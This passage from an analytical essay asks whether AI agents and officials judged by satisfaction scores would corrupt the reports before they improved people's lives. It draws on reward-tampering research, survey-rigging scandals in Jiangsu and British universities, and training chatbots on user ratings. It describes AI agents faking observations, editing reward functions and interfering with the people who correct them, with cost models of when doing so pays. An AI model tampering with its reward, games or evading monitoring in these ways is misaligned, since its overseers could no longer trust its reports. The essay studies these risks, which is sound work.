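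| Mood drug taken knowingly | Slight improvement at most, if only mood changes | No clear answer | Improvement if she still endorses her life |
| Mood drug given secretly | Slight improvement at most, if only mood changes | No clear answer | Corruption if she would object |
| Coached answer | Corruption | Corruption, since the answer is false | Corruption |

Sumner's test fits this argument best. It takes account of how the satisfaction came about, which Sen's test mostly leaves out, and it doesn't require an official to decide what a good life contains. It also suggests an experiment, which is to tell people what has influenced them and ask again. Schwarz and Clore did something close to this when they drew people's attention to the cause of their mood and the effect vanished. (Their original effect was probably much exaggerated, so the example shows how such a check would work better than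 it shows what the check would find.)

The test is hard to apply to values. If the broadcasts contain only true statements about how much worse life is in other countries, the neighbour is better informed than before, and she might stay satisfied whatever else she learned, including the government's reasons for telling her. Sumner's theory leaves room for disagreement about whether a year of carefully selected truths counts as manipulation, and so about whether her satisfaction is still her own. Parents, churches and advertisers also shape what people expect from life.

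It's also unclear whether the neighbour has become more satisfied or has only rescaled her answer. If she has only rescaled it, the broadcasts have corrupted her report, even on the view that wellbeing is just satisfaction.

A counsellor also has to spend hours with each patient, while a broadcast reaches 50 million adults at once. A rule against forged records and coached answers would leave the broadcasts legal, and the ministry could defend them as public information.

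## When will an optimizer corrupt the report instead of improving the life?

The ministry can raise its score for much less with broadcasts than with therapy. Whether it chooses broadcasts depends on its incentive and on what each option costs the ministry itself, so the argument about wellbeing reports has to cover both. AI researchers have mostly analysed the incentive and left out the cost, while economists who study gaming usually take the incentive for granted and ask what happens when falsifying data is costly.

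### Paths from an action to a reward

Everitt and colleagues study reinforcement learning, in which an AI agent learns which actions bring it the most reward. They distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. Sensors collect information about the world, and a program called the reward function turns that information into the observed reward. In a wellbeing survey, the interviews are the sensors, the formula Σwr / Σw is the reward function, and the index is the observed reward.

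To find out where an agent might tamper, they draw a causal influence diagram. It has a square for each decision, a diamond for each reward and a circle for everything else, with an arrow wherever one thing can affect another. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if it lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to its reward. For a wellbeing index, the main paths are:

- Real improvement: action → lives → answers → index
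- Input tampering: action → answers → index
- Reward-function tampering: action → formula → index

Everitt and colleagues use a small game to illustrate both kinds of tampering. An agent moves around a grid and pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area, where its designers want only diamonds.

In the version with input tampering, the reward function receives a view of only four tiles near the agent and gives reward for diamonds that appear in the goal area. One tile adds a fake diamond to this view whenever the agent steps on it. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the maximum reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without ever touching the real diamond.

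In the other version, two settings determine what a diamond and a rock are worth, and the agent can flip each between −1 and +1 by standing on it. The highest-scoring plan is to set both to +1 and collect everything, so the agent does some useful work but also fills the goal area with rocks.

A clerk who changes a 5 to an 8 is committing input tampering, because the formula still works correctly but receives false numbers. Coaching a respondent is input tampering too. An official who cuts the weight on unemployed people is committing reward-function tampering, because every answer stays the same but how much it counts changes. Keeping critics off the committee that revises the formula is also reward-function tampering, of a kind Everitt and colleagues call "feedback tampering", which interferes with the way people correct a reward function.

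They also point out that sharing a camera with the reward function can deter an agent from input tampering, because covering the lens would blind the agent too, and it may need to see to earn more reward. An agent with a separate camera doesn't have this reason to refrain. Similarly, a ministry has tax records, benefit claims and hospital admissions, so it can corrupt the survey and still know how the country is doing.

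Everitt and colleagues note that a missing path in the diagrams proves that an incentive is absent, but an existing path doesn't prove that there is one. An arrow means only that one thing *can* affect another, and the actual effect might be zero. The diagram for a wellbeing index would also look the same whether changing an answer took a phone call or a billion euros. It therefore supports the claim that corrupting the report could benefit the optimizer, but not the claim that doing so takes few resources.

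### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau go further in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* and argue that certain agents *will* tamper. They imagine a "delusion box" between an agent and the world that lets the agent change its observations however it chooses. An agent that maximizes reward would program the box to report the maximum reward, 1, forever.

The agent doesn't even have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest work. Trying the box is worth at least P, because a working box pays 1. Ignoring it is worth at most

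P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1

The second term assumes that honest work would earn the maximum reward of 1 in a world without a box. This assumption favors honest work, so the agent does better by trying the box once P > 1 / (2 − r̄), and perhaps sooner. If we treat an average life satisfaction of 6.5 as a reward of 0.65, the agent tries the box by the time P reaches 74%. At 7.5 the threshold is 80%, so better honest results delay the switch only a little.

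Ring and Orseau also consider an agent that wants to reach a goal as soon as possible, with the value of success halving at every step. Its choice depends on whether faking the goal takes fewer steps than reaching it. If a convincing fake takes 3 steps and the honest route takes 10, the box is worth trying even if its chance of working is only 2^(3−10), or about 0.8%.

The agent that seeks knowledge has little use for the box, because false observations would teach it nothing about the world outside. Similarly, a statistician who only wants to know how people are doing has no reason to falsify a survey.

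These results depend on unusually favourable conditions for tampering. The agents are mathematical ideals that no computer could run, the box does exactly what they ask, and using it carries no penalty. Ring and Orseau point out that the agents can't die, so they have nothing to lose. When they let the world alter the agent's code, the reward-maximizer behaves like an agent that aims only to survive, because it already has the maximum reward and can only lose it. An office that had faked a perfect index would similarly have no reason to do anything except avoid exposure.

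Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that agents need not define their goals by what they observe. If an agent has an accurate model of the world and cares about the state of the world as that model describes it, deluding itself achieves nothing. Hibbard compares this with his not taking up methamphetamine, which would make him stop caring about his health and his wife. His reply amounts to rejecting premise 1, because such an agent would treat a wellbeing report as evidence about people's lives and not as its reward. This shows that a capable agent doesn't have to corrupt its reports, but it doesn't help with an agent whose reward *is* the index.

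### The number on the box

Even an agent that tries to work out what its designers want may end up pursuing the reward itself. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an agent can't tell from its observations whether its goal is the reward or what the reward is supposed to indicate.

Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Suppose a magic box always displays an accurate rating, from 0 to 1, of how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an AI agent as its reward. The agent's data so far fit both the explanation that its reward matches the number on the box and the explanation that it matches the number the camera sees. The agent can test these explanations by holding a piece of paper with a different number in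 front of the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, and from then on its best plan for getting reward is to control what the camera sees.

A wellbeing index is similar to the magic box, except that no survey is as accurate. An AI system that receives the index as its reward could edit a few records and see whether the reward changes. Cohen's "ultimate example" of reinforcement learning is a person at a computer reporting how happy they are with the world, while an AI tries to improve the world by that person's standards.

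The argument has several assumptions. The agent has to be at least as good as a person at guessing where its reward comes from, and it has to plan rationally enough to see that testing its guesses is worthwhile. It can't start out almost certain that the number on the box is what counts. The agent has to lose little by experimenting, and seizing control of the reward has to be possible.

Cohen accepts that these assumptions can fail. For a chess program, the simplest explanation of reward is that it comes from winning. The alternative, that reward comes from a computer on a planet with people who could be manipulated, is needlessly complicated for a program that only moves pieces. A system that runs wellbeing policy is less likely to be protected in this way, because it has to model surveys, databases and officials to do its job.

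Critics dispute that training an agent with reward makes it *pursue* reward. *Reward Function Design* gives one reason for doubt. Agents that plan ahead usually judge their plans with a learned estimate of value, not with the true reward function, and the two can differ in unfamiliar situations. An agent that had only seen honest surveys might have learned to value jobs and good health, and so have no reason to edit a file. It might also have learned to value something nobody intended. Cohen answers that many useful tasks require an agent to keep working out what brings reward as circumstances change, which a fixed set of learned habits can't do.

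The critics have a good case that not every trained system will tamper. Their objection matters less for an optimizer as defined here, which searches for whatever raises the score. Finding out whether real AI systems behave like that requires studying them.

### Adding a price

A lemma in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) shows how much the advantage of tampering depends on there being no penalty for it. ("Wireheading" is an older word for an agent manipulating its own reward.) Africa and Ting assume that tampering is always available and always yields the maximum reward of 1, while honest work yields at most some lower amount, r. Tampering then beats honest work by at least 1 − r, however much the agent cares about the future.

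If each act of tampering subtracts c from the reward, the same reasoning holds only when c is less than 1 − r. With an honest reward r of 0.65, tampering yields more reward when c is less than 0.35.

An experiment by Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, varied this price. Simulated agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They also earned reward for relieving three internal "needs", such as exploring, which built up over time. Some agents had an extra button that reset all the needs at once. This is input tampering, because the button changes what the reward function reads. Without the button, 71 of 80 training runs solved the task. With it, only 2 of 80 did. Metoyer then charged for each press in one version of the task:

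| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

Reaching the goal quickly was worth almost 1, so a charge of about a tenth of that was enough to restore the task completely.

However, Metoyer calculated that the best strategy was to press the button once or twice and still go to the goal. The agents never learned this, and their behaviour stayed close to random. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what a strong optimizer would do, but it does show that easy tampering can distract a weak one from its task even when tampering isn't worth much.

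### A model with two costs

To see how the mix of real and false gains depends on their costs, let T be the reported rise in the index. It has a real part, L, and a false part, m:

T = L + m

Suppose the real part costs aL²/2 and the false part costs bm²/2. The marginal costs are then aL and bm, so each further unit costs more than the last. This is realistic for real improvement, where the easy gains run out, and often for corruption too, since a bigger distortion usually involves more people and is harder to hide.

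An optimizer that has to reach T as cheaply as possible will keep shifting effort to the cheaper side until the marginal costs are equal, at aL = bm. Substituting m = T − L gives

L = bT / (a + b)

If a = 9 and b = 1, L is a tenth of T. A reported rise of one point contains 0.1 points of real improvement and 0.9 points of corruption. This rise takes 0.45 units, while a one-point rise from real improvement alone would take 4.5.

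The optimizer makes some real improvements even though corruption is much cheaper overall, because the first few improvements cost almost nothing. If the cost per point were constant for each method, the optimizer would use only the cheaper one, even if the difference were a penny. For example, if a real one-point gain always cost £6,000 per person and a false one always cost £1, every gain would be false.

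An intermediate case fits wellbeing surveys better. Each further real improvement takes more effort, but someone who controls the data file can add every false point with the same effort. If the marginal effort is 9L for real gains and 0.9 for false ones, the optimizer stops improving lives once the real gain L reaches 0.1, however high its target. Raising the target beyond that adds only false points, so a tenth of a one-point rise is real, but only a twentieth of a two-point rise.

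So far the optimizer has had a fixed target, but it behaves quite differently under other rules. In each row below, a = 9 and b = 1, and the optimizer would produce a real gain of 0.1 points if corruption were impossible.

| What the optimizer is given | Real gain once corruption is possible | False gain |
|---|---|---|
| A target of 0.1 points | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| A budget of 0.045 units, to raise the index as far as it can | 0.03 | 0.28 |
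| A payment of 0.9 units for every point, with no limit | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In every row, a tenth of the reported gain is real, but the harm differs. With a target or a budget, false gains replace real ones. When the optimizer is paid per point without a limit, it still makes every real improvement it would have made without corruption, and adds false gains to them. The index becomes nearly useless, but people's lives are no worse unless the corruption itself hurts them.

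### Access and penalties

Some kinds of corruption have a large initial cost and almost no cost per point. Once someone can change the processing software, adding half a point takes no more work than adding a tenth. Let F be the cost of getting that access, p the chance of being caught and D the penalty. Corruption is cheaper when

F + pD < cost of the real gain

A real gain of half a point for 50 million adults would cost the £150 billion worked out earlier. Suppose corrupting the report requires £20 million for access and carries a 20% chance of a £5 billion penalty. Its expected cost is then £1.02 billion, less than a hundredth of the cost of the real gain. The penalty would have to be about £750 billion for the two costs to be equal.

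For very small gains, improving lives is cheaper than corrupting the report. At the same prices, a real gain of 0.003 points costs only £900 million. An optimizer could therefore behave honestly for years under modest targets, then suddenly switch to corruption when someone raises them. An auditor could infer little about its future behaviour from its honest record.

Both sides of the inequality have to measure what the same optimizer would lose. A minister doesn't pay £150 billion out of her own pocket, but she may lose her job or go to prison for corrupting the report. If the budget already exists, she might lose almost nothing by spending it on real improvement, and even a small risk of prison could deter her from corruption. If no one will give her the money, she can't make real improvements on that scale. Neither public money nor a penalty matters to an AI system unless its objective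 takes them into account.

The chance of being caught can also depend on the scale of the corruption. Cohen thinks an agent that wanted to secure its reward for the long term would find tampering very hard, because people would notice anything short of complete control and switch the agent off. The slow yearly inflation described earlier would attract much less scrutiny.

### A thousand answers for a million lives

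As the first section noted, an optimizer has to reach everybody to improve their lives, but only the people in the sample to corrupt the report. In a city that surveys 1,000 of its million adults, the sample is one adult in a thousand.

At £6,000 per person, a real gain of one point for a year across a million people costs £6 billion. If changing a survey answer by one point also cost £6,000, corrupting a survey of 1,000 people would cost £6 million. The two options would be equally expensive only if changing each answer cost £6 million. So corruption can be a thousand times cheaper even when changing a person's answer costs as much as helping them.

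The model with squared costs also covers the sampling effect. If moving one person's score has the same cost whether the optimizer improves the life or corrupts the answer, a is proportional to the number of people who need help (one million) and b to the number of answers (1,000). Then b / (a + b) = 1 / 1,001, so only about 0.1% of the reported gain is real.

The gap grows with the population because a larger population doesn't need a larger sample. Good sampling therefore makes surveys affordable, but it also leaves fewer answers to corrupt. If the standard deviation is 2 points, a random sample of 1,000 people estimates the average with a standard error of about 0.06 points, whether they represent a city of one million or a country of one billion. In the country, that is one answer for every million people.

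Corrupting a report can require affecting fewer people than improving lives does, but this depends on how the corruption works. A clerk who edits the file has this advantage, as does an official who has the list of respondents. A broadcaster has to reach everyone, although that may not take much effort. A firm that collects a rating from every customer has as many respondents as customers, so corruption is easier only if it takes less effort per person than improvement.

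### Models of gaming

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, use almost the same cost function as the model above. In their theory, people want a better decision from a bank, a search engine or some other decision-maker, and can inflate the data it uses. The cost of a false boost is

boost² / (2 × manipulability × gaming ability)

Manipulability is how easy the data are to falsify in general, and gaming ability is how good a particular person is at falsifying them. In the earlier notation, b is 1 divided by the product of the two. People choose a boost equal to the product of manipulability, gaming ability and the weight the decision-maker puts on the data, so doubling the weight doubles the falsification.

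Gaming causes trouble when some people are better at it than others. If everyone gamed equally well, the decision-maker could subtract the boost. Suppose one town has a true average satisfaction of 7.0 and another has 6.6, but the second town's officials are much better at gaming. At full weight, the first town inflates its score by 0.2 and the second by 0.8, so they report 7.2 and 7.4, and the less satisfied town ranks higher. At half weight, they report 7.1 and 7.0, which restores the correct order.

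Frankel and Kartik treat the boost as pure gaming, so their people can't choose to improve. Xie, Tan and Zhang (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making under Agents with Persistent Improvement*, let people either game or improve. In their model, applicants want to pass a threshold, such as the one for a loan or a university place. Honest effort raises their qualifications gradually, and the reward loses value while they wait. A reward that arrives after H periods is worth 1 / (1 + r)^H of its immediate value, where r measures impatience. If r is 10% a year, success in ten years is worth only 39% of success today. A politician who faces an election in two years may discount the future at a much higher rate than 10%.

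Applicants can instead fake their qualifications, at a cost that depends on how far they are from the threshold, but they may be caught. They also can't rise faster than the quickest honest applicant could, since that would give them away. Xie and colleagues prove that, when the threshold is high enough, nobody cheats once the probability of detection passes a certain level, which is higher for impatient people. If there is no detection, only applicants already close to the threshold cheat, because faking a larger improvement costs more.

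This last result seems to conflict with the earlier one, in which bigger targets encouraged corruption. The difference lies in what makes faking hard. If faking gets steadily harder as the lie grows, a distant target may make people give up altogether, but if the hard part is mostly getting access, a distant target makes cheating more attractive. Coaching respondents one by one is closer to the first case, which Xie and colleagues model, and changing the software is closer to the second.

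They also study a version in which honest gains fade, much as gains in life satisfaction do when people adapt. Applicants then put in limited effort and settle between where they started and the ideal. This version doesn't include cheating, so it can't show directly that fading gains encourage corruption. But they probably do, because fading makes honest effort less rewarding and doesn't affect a falsified record.

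### Does ability favour the honest option?

A more able optimizer should be better at both improving lives and corrupting reports. In the model with a fixed target, the real share of the gain is b / (a + b), where a measures how hard it is to improve lives and b measures how hard it is to corrupt reports. Greater ability therefore raises the real share only if a falls by a larger proportion than b. If both halve, the share stays the same. Suppose a = 9 and b = 1, so the share is 10%. If a falls to 1 and b doesn't change, the share rises to 50%. If instead b falls to 0.1 and a doesn't change, the share drops to about 1%.

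As AI systems become more capable, corrupting reports may get easier faster than improving lives does, because corruption mostly involves information. Once a system has found a way into a database or a message that persuades people, it can reuse it with little extra effort. Real improvement often needs nurses, houses and time, and greater intelligence doesn't make a patient recover overnight. Everitt and colleagues also doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will work indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They expect this but don't prove it. In the model's terms, such an agent could reduce F, b and p together.

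An optimizer may have a lot of room to improve lives, because people currently do it so badly. Among the programmes priced earlier, the most expensive costs about 11,000 times as much per WELLBY as the cheapest, so better knowledge of what works could save enormous sums. An able optimizer might find new treatments, deliver therapy without a counsellor for every patient, or work out which families a programme would help most. These discoveries can also be reused. Auditors can use better AI too, which could make corruption more expensive. If they improve as fast as the optimizer, p might not fall at all.

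Nobody has measured how an optimizer's ability changes the resources it needs to corrupt reports or improve lives, and the answer probably depends on the size of the gain. For small gains, easy and neglected improvements could easily take fewer resources than corruption. For a gain of a full point across a rich country, corruption seems more likely to remain the easier option, because greater ability doesn't remove the sampling effect.

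If an optimizer is rewarded for every reported point, greater ability could lead it to help people more and also corrupt the report more. Suppose the reward is 0.45 units per point. With a = 9 and b = 1, the optimizer produces 0.05 real points and 0.45 false ones. If greater ability halves a and divides b by four, it produces 0.1 real points and 1.8 false ones. People gain twice as much, but the real share of the reported gain falls from 10% to about 5%.

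This can't continue forever, because the life satisfaction scale stops at 10. A country that starts at 6.5 can report a gain of at most 3.5 points. Suppose the optimizer is now paid 4.5 units per point, again with a = 9 and b = 1. Without the ceiling, it would produce 0.5 real points and 4.5 false ones. With the ceiling, real and false points together can't exceed 3.5, and real improvement falls to 0.35. If corruption then becomes ten times cheaper, real improvement falls to about 0.04, because the optimizer can fill nearly all of the remaining scale with false points.

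## Have officials and firms judged by satisfaction scores corrupted them?

Once voters judge a government by a national happiness index, it has a reason to manipulate the index, as the optimizer in these models does. In *Political economy of happiness*, Frey and Gallus (2013) expect governments to do this mainly when they fear losing the next election.

### What a worried government could do

It could start with honest work, such as cutting unemployment or inflation, or ending subsidies for long commutes, which make people unhappy. If that didn't raise the index enough, it could go through the survey from start to finish, looking for easier gains:

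- Before the interviews, it could use the media to lift the public mood, put the questions in a favourable order, and schedule the survey for spring or Valentine's Day.
- It could leave prisoners, immigrants and mentally ill people out of the sample, and let tourists in.
- During the interviews, it could chase contented people who don't reply and forget about those in areas with high unemployment.
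- Afterwards, it could throw out the lowest scores as "outliers", on the grounds that nobody could have meant them.
- If the index still looked bad, it could announce a better one.

Frey and Gallus call these steps dubious, along with handing out a happiness pill, an idea Frey developed further with the economist Alois Stutzer. They reserve the word "illegitimate" for deleting unhappy people's answers and inventing happy ones. They think computerised surveys make this easier because nobody can trace an answer back to a piece of paper.

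Some of these steps would achieve very little. The weather has no systematic effect on life satisfaction in large samples, so waiting for spring is probably useless. Leaving out a small group also does little. If 1% of the population scores 2 points below everyone else, excluding them raises the average by 0.02 points.

Throwing out low scores works much better. Suppose the true average is 6.5, and 4% of respondents give answers that average 1. Without them, the average is 6.73. That 0.23-point gain is twice what the country in the earlier example would get from finding every unemployed person a job and successfully treating half of its depressed people.

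A survey's location can also affect its results. In a poll that named Beijing China's happiest city, passers-by at ten bus stops in each city pressed a button with a smiling or a crying face. Zhou (2009) reports in a newspaper column, *Don't worry, bei happy*, that people near a park pressed the smile more often than people near a hospital. Zhou saw no sign that the pollsters had tampered with the data, but anyone who wanted a city to score higher could have picked stops near parks.

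### Voters who answer strategically

Citizens may also distort the index. In their other 2013 article, Frey and Gallus give the example of a left-wing voter under a right-wing government who understates her happiness to punish the politicians in power, while a right-wing voter overstates his. Frey and Gallus think people can do this "at no cost" because nobody can observe how happy someone really is. Only a bad conscience might stop a respondent, and they doubt that it bothers most people.

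The coin-flipping experiment described earlier suggests that lying bothers people more than that. Participants could have claimed ten heads without getting caught, but most evidently lied a little or not at all. The stakes were small, though, and a political grudge might be a stronger motive.

Frey and Gallus also say that nobody can predict whether strategic answers will raise or lower the index, since that depends on how many people are on each side and how much they exaggerate. Suppose 45% of people support the government and add half a point to their answers, 35% oppose it and subtract half a point, and the rest answer honestly. The index is then 0.05 points too high. If a scandal reverses the sizes of the two groups, the index becomes 0.05 points too low, a fall of 0.1 points even though nobody's life has changed. Strategic answers therefore make the index harder to interpret, but a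 government can't rely on them to raise it.

Frey and Gallus's evidence that governments manipulate data comes from other statistics. Argentina reported inflation of 9.7% when the true rate was reportedly close to 24%. Greece and Italy understated their budget deficits, and several governments have made unemployment look lower by not counting the long-term unemployed. These cases make the prediction believable, but none involves a happiness index, and they admit that there is little research on how much governments manipulate data.

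### The right answers in Jiangsu

Local officials in Jiangsu, a province on China's east coast, corrupted a survey that included a happiness question, if press reports are right. The provincial government wanted to know which places had become a "well-off society" (*xiaokang*, roughly middle-class comfort), so it had interviewers phone a random sample of residents. These surveys were a major initiative launched under the provincial party secretary, Li Yuanchao, so local leaders had good reason to want their area to pass.

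Around the end of 2008, the survey came to Shiqiao, a town on the edge of Nanjing. The blogger Guo Yukuan, retelling a report in the *Nanjing Morning News*, writes that villagers received a booklet of sample answers to sixteen questions. The correct answer was more than 8,000 yuan for the family's income in 2008 and between 90 and 100 for the last question, which asked people to rate their happiness from 0 to 100.

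Village officials also said that anyone who got the call and gave the correct answers would receive 2,000 yuan, or about $290 at the time. According to Guo, 8,000 yuan was the annual income of a whole family, which would make the prize worth three months' income. But an answer sheet from nearby Gaochun, apparently for the same survey, lists 8,000 yuan as the income per person. If that is right, the prize was about one month's income for a family of three. It was worth more, relative to income, to anyone who earned less than the booklet told them to claim.

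Suppose the bribe persuaded someone who would have answered 70 to say 95, equivalent to 2.5 points on the usual scale from 0 to 10. The officials would have paid about $116 per point, not much less than the $132 that a WELLBY costs through charitable cash transfers. They could afford it because only the people in the sample would get the money. It's unclear whether anyone ever collected it.

On the day of the survey, many home telephones in Shiqiao stopped working. Some residents dialled their own number from a mobile and heard it ring, while the phone in front of them stayed silent. More than 100 people turned up to complain. Most of those affected were poor or had quarrelled with officials. Their phones started working again in the afternoon, just after the survey ended.

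The officials in Shiqiao seem to have corrupted both the respondents, with the booklet and the prize, and the instrument, by cutting people out of the sample. The exclusions would have helped the script work, because people who had fallen out with the village leadership were the most likely to ignore it or tell the interviewer about it.

The Gaochun sheet is firmer evidence than the story from Shiqiao, because a photograph of it exists. China Digital Times' *How Local Officials in Jiangsu Manipulate “Well-off Society” Survey Results* translates it in full. The sheet begins with the interviewer's introduction, so whoever wrote it seems to have had the questionnaire in advance. Residents were to say that the county was well-off, that their lives had improved since 2007, and that they were "satisfied" or "pretty satisfied" with their housing, the roads, the air and the water. The sheet contains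 no happiness score. A note at the bottom tells people to answer truthfully about other things, such as age and address.

China Digital Times also translates an anonymous blogger's account of schools elsewhere in Jiangsu that gave pupils the day off. The pupils had to sit by the phone at home, answer it before their parents could, and recite the prepared answers.

Zhou describes a similar script from a county in Nantong, further east. Rural residents had to report an income of 8,500 yuan and urban residents 16,500, and everybody had to say they were "satisfied" with their housing, roads and surroundings. People in China had begun to joke by putting *bei*, which marks the passive voice, in front of verbs where it makes no grammatical sense, to suggest that somebody had forced or faked the action. In this usage, the county's residents had been "well-offed" (*bei xiaokang*).

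Several of these accounts are second-hand, and one is an anonymous blog post. But they come from different places and describe the same method, so they are hard to dismiss as an isolated prank. We can't tell from them how much the coaching raised the scores, because nobody knows what the residents would have said without it.

They also differ from what Frey and Gallus had in mind. The provincial government asked the questions and presumably wanted to know the answers. The officials who corrupted the survey were lower-ranking and had no access to the data file, but they had everyone's phone number. The happiness question was only one of sixteen, and the officials scripted answers about income just as readily. The case shows that officials will corrupt wellbeing reports along with everything else that counts towards a target, but it is not evidence that wellbeing reports attract more corruption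 than other self-reported figures.

### Satisfied students

Universities in Britain face a similar temptation with the National Student Survey, which asks undergraduates to rate their courses and feeds into league tables. The survey measures satisfaction with a service rather than wellbeing, and a student can be happy with her lectures but unhappy in general. But the incentive is much the same, and there is a rough count of complaints because a public body investigated them.

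In 2008, students taped a senior lecturer in psychology at Kingston University telling them that nobody would want to employ them if Kingston came bottom of the tables (Newman, 2008, *Students urged to inflate national survey marks to improve job options*). "If you think something is a four (out of five), give it a five", she said, because everybody else was doing the same. The university regretted the comments, called them an isolated incident and suggested that she hadn't meant them entirely literally.

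Other universities used gentler methods. London Metropolitan's business school asked staff to repeatedly show students a slide telling them to "seriously reflect" on their answers because these affected the reputation of their university and of their own award. The slide also said there were better places than the survey to raise immediate and specific concerns (Attwood 2008, *Probe ordered into 'manipulation'*). Anglia Ruskin's vice-chancellor wrote to all staff that students needed to understand how their ratings affected the perceived value of their degrees.

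The milder cases are hard to classify because what these students heard about league tables was probably true, and telling people the consequences of a survey isn't lying. But the information has no bearing on how good the teaching was, so it could change an honest answer only by making it less honest.

If employers read the league tables, a student who gives her course a low mark also hurts her own job prospects. Someone who reports low life satisfaction usually loses nothing, and under some policies she might even gain. For instance, if the government sent extra money to the unhappiest districts, residents would want to push the score down, while local officials judged by it would want to push it up.

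By 2016, the funding council for English universities had looked into 30 allegations in seven years. Most concerned emails, briefings and the like, but in six cases staff were under suspicion of helping to fill in the survey themselves. Times Higher Education's *NSS manipulation claims ‘raise questions’ about data reliability* (2016) gives the outcomes of the 27 investigations that had finished:

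| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Council suppressed the course's results as unreliable | 4 |
| Council asked the university to take specific action | 17 |
| Not enough evidence | 6 |

The council replied that these were very small numbers for a survey of hundreds of thousands of students a year, and that it saw no evidence of a wide-scale problem. If we assume that 200 institutions took part each year, there was one allegation for about every 47 annual results. But the number of allegations is a poor guide to the number of incidents, because reporting one meant complaining about something that was supposed to help students find jobs, and the council usually asked the accused university to investigate itself. The council also refused to name the universities involved, saying they would be less frank if it did.

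Eighteen of the 30 allegations came in 2014 or later. Staff may have been cheating more, or students may have become more willing to report it.

The answers had also become more suspicious. The share of online respondents who gave the same answer to every question, usually a positive one, rose from 1% in 2005 to 6.1% in 2014. Pressure from universities might explain this, but so might boredom. Either way, it wouldn't have distorted the scores much. If all those students had gone from an average of 4 to straight fives, the overall average would have risen by 0.06 on the five-point scale.

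In 2016 the government also confirmed plans to use the survey in a new rating of university teaching, which could affect the fees universities could charge. Although the teaching had not changed, the National Union of Students voted to sabotage or boycott the survey in protest at how the government intended to use the answers. Frey and Gallus expect citizens to behave in this way, though the students announced their plan in advance.

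### When everybody gives a five

The Kingston lecturer's excuse was that everybody else was doing it, which would put pressure on any university to join in. Suppose ten universities all deserve a 4. If nine of them persuade their students to answer 5, the honest one comes last, although its teaching is just as good. It can improve its teaching, which might take years, or it can ask its students for a 5 as well. Once it does, all ten are level again, at a higher score that no longer measures their teaching.

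On an online marketplace, this can happen without coaching. A buyer who knows that most sellers have nearly five stars will hesitate to give four stars for decent service, since that would hurt the seller. So the buyer gives five, the average rises a little, and the next buyer finds a four even harsher. Economists call this reputation inflation. It resembles rescaling, because the meaning of each number changes, but here buyers may know that they are being generous.

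Higher star ratings could also mean that sellers have improved. One way to check is to collect a second rating that the seller never sees and can't be helped or hurt by. If both ratings rise, buyers are probably happier, but if only the public rating rises, buyers have lowered their standards.

People answering a wellbeing survey have less reason to inflate their scores, because one person's answer barely affects anyone and nobody publishes it under a name. Officials could still feel pressure to inflate the results. If a province ranks its towns by happiness and the neighbouring towns report 95, a town that honestly reports 70 will seem to be doing very badly.

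### How common is it?

These cases all became public because a booklet, photograph or tape leaked. Officials who let people answer as they like don't make the news, so these scandals can show that corruption happens but not how often.

Leaks also give a distorted picture of how scores are corrupted. Most known cases involve coaching, but that may only be because coaching is the easiest kind of corruption to expose. Officials who coach a whole town have to tell the whole town about the scheme, and a lecturer who tells a full room to inflate their marks may be recorded, whereas a clerk who edits a file might need no accomplices.

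A better base rate comes from the China Family Panel Studies, a Peking University survey in which nobody was looking for a scandal. The survey recorded how its interviewers worked. In *社会调查质量研究* (a study of survey quality), 严, 邱 and colleagues (2015) used data from 2010 to look for interviewers who skipped a question and filled in the answer themselves. They found at least one such answer in 8.4% of the questionnaires for rural adults. These interviewers apparently had no stake in the answers and probably just wanted to finish sooner.

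That figure counts questionnaires with at least one invented answer, so the share of all answers that were invented must be much lower. Even if interviewers had invented the life satisfaction answer in every one of those questionnaires, and made it 2 points too high each time, the average would have been off by only 0.17 points. Carelessness on this scale is a modest problem, but an organised effort to raise the score could distort the average far more with the same technique. However, the study also found that monitoring and intervention cut the practice significantly.

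The scandals from Jiangsu and Britain date from 2008 to 2016, and practice may have improved since. But China's statistics bureau evidently still thinks the risk deserves a warning. Its rulebook for a 2026 survey of satisfaction with public services, *基本公共服务满意度调查制度* (国家统计局, 2025), opens with extracts from the national statistics law. These forbid heads of local government to alter the data, tell or hint to respondents that they should give false answers, or retaliate against anyone who refuses. The Shiqiao booklet and the prize would both break that rule. The law also gives everyone the right to report such cheating, but a villager who did so would be accusing the people who run her village.

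## Do AI systems trained on people's approval take the cheaper route?

Chatbot users can often rate an answer with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and some developers train their models on these ratings. As with the student survey, whoever has an incentive to get a high rating also talks to the people who give it. But a chatbot leaves a full transcript, and researchers can train it under different incentives and compare the results.

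### From a thumbs-up to a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the language models behind ChatGPT. A model writes responses to a prompt, and the training process scores each one using several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. Training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

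In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta found that only about 0.1% of their chatbot's messages received a heart from users. They therefore trained a second model on a million examples to predict how likely a response was to get a heart, and used its predictions as a reward.

People who give a thumbs-up or a heart are rating one answer, usually within moments of reading it, while a life satisfaction survey asks them to rate their whole life. Someone who gets painful but sound advice may give it a thumbs-down and be better off a year later. Survey interviewers are also usually strangers, whereas the chatbot has just been talking to the person who rates it. This is like having the ministry's own counsellor conduct the wellbeing interview at the end of each session.

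Experiments with thumbs-up ratings can show whether an AI system learns in training to use an easier way of getting good reports from people when there is one, but they can't show directly how a system would treat a wellbeing survey.

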